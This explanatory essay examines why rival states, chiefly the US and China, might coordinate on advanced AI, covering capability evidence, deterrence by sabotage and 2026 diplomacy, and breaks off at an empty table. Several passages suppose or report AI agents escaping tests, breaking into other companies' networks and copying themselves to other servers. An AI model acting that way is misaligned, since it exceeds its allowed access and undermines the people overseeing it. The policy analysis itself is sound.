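# Why states would coordinate on advanced AI, and whether their reasons last as AI grows more capable

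## What does it mean for states to coordinate on advanced AI?

States coordinate on advanced AI when they adjust their actions on AI to take account of each other's, whether by warning one another of accidents or accepting binding limits on what they build. Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose systems and their successors. It includes systems, so far hypothetical, that would outperform humans at nearly all mental work. Researchers call these superintelligence, which US officials now shorten to "SI".

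A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the leading AI systems. Both governments expect AI to bring wealth and military strength, and neither wants the other to gain these first. This can lead to a race, in which states develop or deploy AI faster than they would if their rivals held back. Rivals might still coordinate because of a shared fear, most often the fear of losing control, meaning that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. The control motive is the wish to keep humans in control of powerful AI, where that wish is a reason for states to coordinate.

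### Degrees of coordination

Coordination can require very little of a government. American and Chinese officials exchanged views on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and neither side had to change anything it was doing. Incident warnings require somewhat more. If an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision) escaped from a test at an American company and started probing servers in Shanghai, a prompt call from Washington might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. Washington announced a channel for such calls after the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026. Shared testing goes further. In 2024, government AI institutes from several countries ran common tests on the same model and compared results, though no Chinese body took part.

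Limits on use restrict what a state does with systems it already has. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a loosely worded limit of this kind, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Limits on development would stop states from building certain systems. One proposal, not yet adopted, is a treaty that would forbid any training run (the computation that produces a model) above a set amount of computing power.

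Governments give up much more as they move along this range. A government that gives incident warnings loses a little secrecy. If it accepts a limit on use, it still owns the system and could resume using it within days of a rival's cheating. If it accepts a limit on development, it gives up the capability itself, which it could not quickly build in an emergency. A fear strong enough to make governments keep a telephone line open may therefore be far too weak to make them stop a training run, and evidence that they will do the first is weak evidence that they will do the second.

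### Motive, deal and compliance

A state's reason for wanting an AI agreement, the terms of that agreement, and the state's reason for continuing to comply are separate, but people who discuss AI treaties often confuse them. For example, a state might agree to a cap on computing power because it fears losing control of AI, but comply for a different reason, such as the risk of being caught or of losing valuable trade.

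An agreement between states can fail even if their reasons for making it haven't changed. For example, two states might cap the size of training runs because both fear what larger systems would do. Later, a new method lets a laboratory get the same result with a tenth of the computing power, in a building that satellites couldn't identify. Both governments are as afraid as before, but verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, no longer works. Each state, while complying itself, now has to worry about defection, in which the other breaks the agreement openly or in secret. The worst case is breakout, a fast advance by a cheating or departing state before others can respond. Even a small chance of breakout matters a great deal if it might bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

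Even with better inspection, some deals that would benefit both sides would still fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once its power or incentives change. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise between governments that are entirely honest about their present intentions.

An agreement can also outlast the motive for it. Two states might set up an incident line because they fear runaway AI systems, lose that fear over a decade of uneventful use, and keep the line because it costs almost nothing and prevents misunderstandings about ordinary hacking. A leader's sincere alarm, or its fading, is therefore only a limited guide to how long an agreement will last.

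### Nominal and effective control

"Human control" is just as easy to misread. A person has nominal control of an AI system when they have the formal authority to approve or stop what it does. Effective control requires the information, time and practical means to change what it does. An officer who must press a button before a system fires, but has only four seconds and a one-line summary to go on, has nominal control and hardly any effective control.

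Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom define control before describing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which includes reacting fast enough. The parts of the system must pursue goals that fit the overall one. The officer with four seconds lacks control despite having formal authority, because the officer fails on sensing and reaction time.

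This definition is wider than the one in most of the work that Chin and colleagues survey, which treats loss of control as a failure to constrain the AI itself. They ask instead whether people can still get what they want. On their account, humans can lose control even if no machine gains it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The narrower definition is more practical for a government deciding whether to hand a task to AI. The wider one is still useful as a warning, because a government could have perfect command of its AI and still lose control of a crisis.

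They also point out that control is always relative to someone, and to some level of goal. This matters a good deal for diplomacy because two presidents can both endorse "human control" while each means his own government's control over its own systems. If a hostile president fully controls an AI, that may not reassure people in the other country at all.

### Four roles for an AI system

Delegation means handing a decision, or its execution, to an AI system. How much a state delegates depends on whether it has the system advise, plan, carry out actions or initiate them. Suppose malicious code begins to shut down substations in a country's power grid.

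As an adviser, the AI system examines the code, compares it with earlier intrusions and reports that a particular foreign military unit is probably responsible. Officials weigh the report against other intelligence and decide what to do, and they are free to ignore it. Their effective control depends on whether any of them can tell a good attribution from a bad one in the time available.

As a planner, the system works out which substations to cut off from the network, which to restore from backups, and how to disable the attacking servers. Officials approve or reject the plan, and human operators enter the commands. The officials' choice has already narrowed, since they may never hear of the options the system discarded.

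If the system is the executor, it carries out the plan itself once officials approve it. When the attackers shift to other servers, some of them in a third country, the system changes its targets within seconds. Officials approved the plan before this change. They can still order a halt if they notice the change in time and stopping halfway would not leave the grid worse off.

As an initiator of action, the system detects the code and starts the response without a new order, following standing instructions that someone wrote months earlier. Humans then control the system through those instructions and their power to call it off. If the attacker's government has done the same, the two systems could trade several rounds of attacks before either side has alerted a minister.

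A system's capability does not determine the role a government gives it. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on warships since 1980, is far simpler than a modern language model, yet it can detect an incoming missile and fire on it without a human command. A government could also limit a much more capable system to giving advice. More capable systems do make delegation more tempting, though, because a state could hand them more tasks without being obviously reckless.

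### How far systems have come by late 2026

The best-known measure of that range comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR would expect the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model it then fits a logistic curve, in effect

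p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, b the steepness of the curve and h the horizon: when t equals h, p is one half. The figure describes how hard a task the model can manage. It does not tell anyone how long the model can run unattended.

The time horizon on METR's original set of tasks doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

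The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, with anything from no cut to 60% possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

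METR's newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on work that a computer can check, but did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether to retaliate for a cyberattack looks much more like these judgment tasks than like debugging.

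The developers publish their own figures on how much AI research their models now do. Anthropic announced on 17 September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), though none of that work was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*). The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have built an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, of 18 November, reported that between March and October the company's agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of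 four to eight hours.

Those rates are impressive for a research assistant but alarming for any system that must not fail. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, estimates how long a task AI can complete with 80% success on real work inside companies. The estimate is about 9 minutes for Google and, after adjusting for faulty tools and unclear instructions, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast, which would explain part of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives similar evidence. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

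METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of a developer so far. According to its main conclusions, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research, chiefly as an assistant to human staff. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speedup.

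Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company did so because the material could help competitors speed up their research. An inspector from a rival state would face a much stronger version of the same objection. Any deal that tightens when AI reaches some level of capability needs both sides to agree on when that has happened, and even friendly experts with access to the building currently give a range of 1.3 to 3.

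On this evidence, AI systems can already advise, and can plan and carry out many well-specified technical tasks with people close by to catch failures. If they keep improving, governments will face the control motive in different circumstances. While AI only advises, a government can guard against bad advice largely on its own, with better analysts and a second opinion. Once rival states' systems carry out actions and initiate them, each state's safety depends on how the other has set up its systems, which gives both a stronger reason to talk. If the systems come to seem dependable, governments' fear of losing control may fade just as the benefits of winning grow. A promise to keep humans in control may no longer mean much if the systems seem too powerful for anyone to command. The question is whether a reason for states to coordinate at one level of capability weakens, strengthens or changes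 its meaning at the next.

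## What reasons could bring rival states to agree?

Rival states could agree on advanced AI because both fear the technology, because each fears the other, or because a deal would make them richer. If Washington and Beijing both fear an AI system that nobody can stop, a safeguard that reassures one can also reassure the other. But if each fears falling behind the other, an American lead that reassures Washington will alarm Beijing. They can address this second kind of fear only through a trade in which each gives up some strength in return for the other's restraint, though each would prefer that only the other held back.

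### Losing control of AI

The fear that AI could escape human control gives leaders a reason to want an agreement only if they also believe the harm would reach their own country no matter who built the system. They must also believe that their own laboratories are not much safer than their rival's. A president who fears losing control of AI but thinks American companies are careful and Chinese ones are reckless has a reason to build the system first, or to wreck the Chinese project.

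If leaders hold all these beliefs, the agreement that fits is a limit on development, because a system nobody can control is dangerous wherever it runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion, argues that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives rather than tools like nuclear weapons, so the state that won the race would not control what it had built. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state, though that depends on how leaders weigh the danger against the benefits of winning.

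The main weakness of this motive is that it depends on a forecast. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that even people who expect AI to end humanity are vague about how it would happen. He reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10%. A minister who accepts that estimate should want a cap on AI development, but one who thinks it is a hundred times too high may want only a hotline. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests in 2026, but these incidents don't settle the disagreement. Officials could see them as an early sign of runaway AI or as the result of a poorly isolated test environment, and could support a channel for incident warnings in either case.

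### War that nobody intended

A state can also fear that a machine's error, or fighting at machine speed, will start a war that neither side wants. To seek an agreement for this reason, it must believe that its rival wants to avoid that war too. It doesn't need a view on superintelligence, so this fear can move governments that find talk of extinction absurd.

In the clearest recent case, a chatbot's error reportedly almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the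 cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the goods. The analyst then had AI rewrite the finding in the standard format of an intelligence report, which made it look like the reports officers were used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake. The account comes from unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

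*Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, cites the ship in calling for US–China hotlines to deal with "algorithmic false alarms". It attributes the incident to an automated surveillance platform, but in CNN's account a human analyst asked a chatbot and passed on the answer. The difference affects the remedy. A second look by American officials averted the clash, and Washington can require second looks without China's help. A hotline would have let the Americans ask Beijing about the cargo, but commanders in the middle of a war would have been unlikely to believe the reply.

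Hotlines and notification make more sense when both sides' machines encounter each other, for instance when two uncrewed vessels collide and neither government knows whether the other ordered it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for such cases, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The new agreement would give governments a forum for exchanging information about military systems that use machine learning. The motive also supports bans on particular uses, especially in nuclear command. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust a better machine might have believed the warning because of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated systems.

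The same article explains why the danger may be exaggerated. Armed forces want reliable weapons, and they test them. Leaders also dislike limiting their own choices in a crisis, so they have little reason to automate a nuclear launch unless they fear losing their arsenal in a surprise attack. If that is right, nuclear powers confident they could strike back will avoid the worst uses of AI with or without an agreement, and those without that confidence will be the hardest to persuade.

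Another weakness is that some governments find the risk of accidents useful. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two adversaries hold matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match, but each can make a fire more likely and hope that the other backs down first.

### Criminals and terrorists

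States might also cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from third parties. They would have to believe that advanced models can help a small group make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and that a model stolen in one country could cause damage in another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers this spread of weapons of mass destruction a greater threat to national security than AI-driven war between great powers.

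An agreement based on this motive would resemble nuclear nonproliferation, with common rules on guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tracking advanced chips and testing models before release. Great powers would find such rules relatively easy to accept, since they could keep and improve their own systems.

But a frightened government can do much of this alone, and can direct it against its rival. Persuasion's essay describes how Anthropic released a scaled-back version of its Mythos model under the name Fable 5. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, and the company had to disable both. The ban may have kept some criminals out, but it also excluded all law-abiding foreign users, and the US didn't need to negotiate with Beijing to impose it. A state that uses AI for its own hacking will also be reluctant to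 sign rules that could expose its methods.

### A rival's decisive advantage

Rival states could agree because they fear each other. That fear can lead to an agreement only if a government believes that a lead in AI could let one state dominate others, that its rival would use such a lead to do so, and that it cannot safely count on winning the race itself. Each side would then agree to stop short of some threshold and let the other check that it had.

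In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might find a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no American promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia. They think the most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either side could get so far ahead, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that could not be closed.

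Fearon is sceptical that AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every warhead at the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse realistically. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and keep its systems off any network. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, so a government might attack to prevent an advantage that its rival could never have achieved.

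This fear can lead to a treaty or to a missile strike. A state that expects subjugation if its rival succeeds should be willing to make large concessions in exchange for the rival's restraint, but also to run great risks to stop the rival by force. Which it chooses depends largely on whether it can check the rival's promises and whether it thinks there is still time to negotiate. Even where talks are possible, this fear gives the state that believes itself ahead the least reason to sign.

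### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this danger could restrain states. They describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American laboratory has set thousands of AI agents to design their own successors without human researchers. Chinese operatives might first corrupt a training run in a way that looks like an ordinary bug. If the work continued, China might escalate to an open cyberattack, then a strike on the data centre or its power supply, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. American officials who foresee this escalation have a reason not to start such a project, and Chinese officials face the same threat from the United States.

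The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack, but MAIM works by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They expect it to hold only for some years, until states can build something they can verify. They also see it as a path to agreement, because a government that dislikes being sabotaged may come to prefer inspections, which would give its rival a reason to stop the sabotage.

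Advocates of treaties have also relied on the threat of force. When the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, he wrote that its members should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. His threat would enforce an agreement, while the threats in MAIM come before any agreement and may or may not lead to one.

### Criticisms of MAIM and its authors' replies

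Critics of MAIM most often object that its red line, the act that is supposed to trigger sabotage, is unclear. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists a clear red line among the things that nuclear deterrence has and MAIM lacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives more detail in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Companies automate their research gradually, so there may never be a day when a rival can say they have crossed the line. A model's abilities can also grow after training in ways its own developers didn't foresee, and a foreign spy will know less than they do. MIRI adds that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. METR had trouble determining the pace of research at Anthropic even with the company's cooperation, which supports the critics.

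Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could meet a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a laboratory could cross the line in MAIM with nothing visible from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this objection. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say any race for superintelligence would have this problem, and they hope the threat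 of sabotage will induce states to open their laboratories. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it.

Another criticism is that sabotage would only delay a determined state. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either, though it concedes that the sample is small.

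Simple arithmetic shows why delay may be too little. Let G be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, s the chance that sabotage stops its project for good, and C the total cost of trying, including any punishment. Going ahead looks worthwhile when

(1 − s) × G > C.

If G is a hundred times C, sabotage must succeed at least 99% of the time to remove the incentive. A rival that cannot sabotage that reliably has to raise C by threatening things other than the AI project. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the act painful even if it succeeds but carries more risk of escalation. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might hold back at lower odds of sabotage than the formula implies. Leaders who expect to be conquered if they come second might not. Political scientist Iskander Rehman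 and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a state that halts its own program loses much the same thing as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and would not change course, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They also think sabotage would be more effective than MIRI supposes, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a blockade of chip supplies could last for years.

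Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They may be right, but both governments will describe their own conduct as self-defence, and neither can use this argument to prove it to the other.

A harder problem may be whether MAIM can last as AI advances. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement needs laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for a foreign state to watch and disable them. Those demands conflict, and a government that takes misuse seriously will tighten security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI-driven surveillance and better defences shut out saboteurs and hackers, only the threat of missile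 strikes will remain, and a peace that depends on threatening such strikes over a computer program would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to harden their projects too far, and to agree on escalation ladders and inspections. These measures would probably make MAIM safer, but they already require much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders can see. States would then have more time to respond before anyone had a decisive advantage. But they would also have to give up more of AI's benefits because of a danger that is still some way off.

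### A government's hold on power

Rulers may worry more about their own hold on power than about their country or humanity. AI could help their opponents organise and spread tailored propaganda. It could also let a company or a faction of the army seize power without the thousands of people whose obedience a coup normally requires. Fearon warns of a similar danger in AI-enabled "mass subversion", meaning campaigns that undermine a society's cohesion. Advocates of AI treaties seldom appeal to rulers' fear of losing power, perhaps because few governments would want to admit to it.

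This fear can produce an agreement only if rulers believe that they cannot deal with the threat at home and that foreign restraint would help. Two governments might then promise not to use AI to stir up unrest in each other's countries, or agree to stop their companies from releasing models that are especially good at persuasion. Rulers have reason to doubt both beliefs. Governments can censor, regulate or take over companies without asking anyone abroad, and AI surveillance may strengthen a government's control more than AI propaganda weakens it. Governments are also tempted to encourage unrest in rival countries, particularly when nobody can prove who is behind it.

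### The interests of middle powers

Most states will neither build the leading AI systems nor write the rules for them, but will be affected by both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars dispute which of these states count as middle powers. In debates about AI, the term usually means countries other than the United States and China that have some influence in the industry, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. These countries will suffer the consequences if the superpowers lose control of AI, despite having had no say, and may become dependent on one superpower if it wins.

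To act on this, a middle power must believe it has leverage, and it does have some. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips. A coalition of middle powers could withhold supplies from anyone who builds superintelligence, including the superpowers, and demand a ban in return for trade. The coalition would be vulnerable because Washington or Beijing could privately offer each member a deal or threaten to punish it, and the first to give in would lose the least.

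Forethought, a research group, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and imagines an outcome in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. It argues that middle powers should help the United States, which needs allies to stay ahead of China, and use that need as leverage. Following this advice would make a US–China agreement less likely, because it would strengthen one of the racers. The survey of twenty jurisdictions reports the view of the policy writer Anton Leicht that these states never had much power to restrain frontier AI through their domestic laws and that trying now harms them. Middle powers do want a say, but that could lead them either to push for an agreement or to back one side in the race.

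### Protecting and sharing economic gains

A state might accept limits in return for money, chips or access to markets. It would do so only if it believed that a dependable share of the gains from AI was worth more than a chance at nearly all of them, and that the other side would deliver what it promised. MIRI suggests that credible promises to share benefits could accompany threats, so that a state would gain something by holding back besides avoiding what was threatened.

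Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, make the most developed commercial case for agreement. They think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are so alike that any inspection close enough to tell them apart would also reveal a country's military and business secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by building them on distinct hardware. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut non-compliant ones out of valuable markets. The cartel would not necessarily limit how capable military AI became.

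Wealth from AI also buys military strength, which weakens the economic motives for agreement. A country that shares its gains may be arming its rival. The rival, while it waits for its share, must trust a partner that could grow strong enough to keep everything, which is a form of the commitment problem.

### How greater capability might change each motive

For each motive, the table gives a hypothesis about how more capable AI would affect it if the rival's conduct and the ease of verification stayed the same. A stronger motive, such as greater fear of a rival's decisive advantage, does not always make an agreement more likely.

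| Motive | Agreement it best supports | Effect of more capable AI | Reason for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Cap on development | Strengthen | A system that escaped would do more harm and be harder to stop |
| Unintended war | Hotline, incident rules, ban on some military uses | Unclear | Machines may make fewer errors, but people may check them less and let them do more |
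| Criminals and terrorists | Common security and release rules | Strengthen | Small groups could do greater damage with less skill |
| A rival's decisive advantage | Mutual cap with inspection | Strengthen | Coming second would look more dangerous, which favours both treaties and attacks |
| A government's hold on power | Promise not to interfere in each other's politics | Unclear | AI could help both the opposition and the police |
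| Middle powers' wish for a say | Coalition for a ban, or a bargain with one superpower | Strengthen | Dependence would cost more, though leverage might shrink as the leaders need allies less |
| Economic gains | Benefit sharing, common market standards | Weaken | The total would grow, but a state that expected to win could hope to take nearly all of it |

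## What reasons have governments given so far?

Governments have named only some of these reasons in public. Since 2023 they have mostly warned that people might misuse advanced AI or that humans might lose control of it. In 2026 American officials added that an accident involving AI could cause a misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing. The promises governments have made for these reasons would be easy to keep, and none limits what a state may build.

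### Statements before 2026

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. That harm might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where a system does something other than what people wanted. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They thought states should deal with the risks together because many of them cross borders.

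From the start, the declaration listed the fear of losing control of AI alongside concerns about bias, privacy and disinformation, and hopes for economic growth. A government could endorse the text because it feared runaway AI, or because it didn't want others to write the rules without it. Either way, it promised little more than to keep studying the risks and meet again.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima a year later, they addressed a much narrower subject, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the pledge, but neither gave a reason for it. The fear that a malfunction might start a war would be reason enough. The pledge was also easy to make, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, and Xi seems very unlikely to have wanted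 to share the decision with a machine.

A government's stated reason for coordinating on AI can evidently disappear after one election. The official American view changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, although the technology had not become safer. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

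### The channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced afterwards that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would open a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit. Both spoke of "strategic stability", but the US government promoted deals while the Chinese government promoted a doctrine. She thinks the ambiguity was useful to both.

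The United States and China began the AI talks in September as part of trade negotiations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although their officials had already held one in Geneva in 2024.

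Meanwhile, Trump said publicly that he wanted no new rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that AI would be a big topic at his summit with Xi in Washington, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control".

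On 25 September the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. In nearly identical passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits", but neither named a specific risk. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official Chinese account of the leaders' conversation was more specific, with Xi telling Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

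The United States and China gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House claimed that both sides would call it "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the state news agency Xinhua used only "AI" in *Urgent* (2026). The difference matters less than it seems, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. The channel is therefore meant for the systems companies run today, and either government can use it before any machine outperforms all humans.

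Nobody has said publicly which incidents would justify one government contacting the other. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

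The choice of threshold depends on which fear the channel is meant to address. Suppose a model in an American laboratory copies itself to another of the company's servers and staff shut it down within the hour. If the two governments mainly fear misunderstandings, Washington has no reason to tell Beijing, because nothing crossed a border. If they fear losing control of AI, they should want to hear about it, since a Chinese laboratory might be about to make the same mistake. The American proposal, which covers only incidents related to national security, fits the fear of misunderstanding better.

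### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This was close to Xi's language, though Bessent warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

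Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a new agreement that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua, gives the Chinese account. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, but it does not mention military decisions.

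| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
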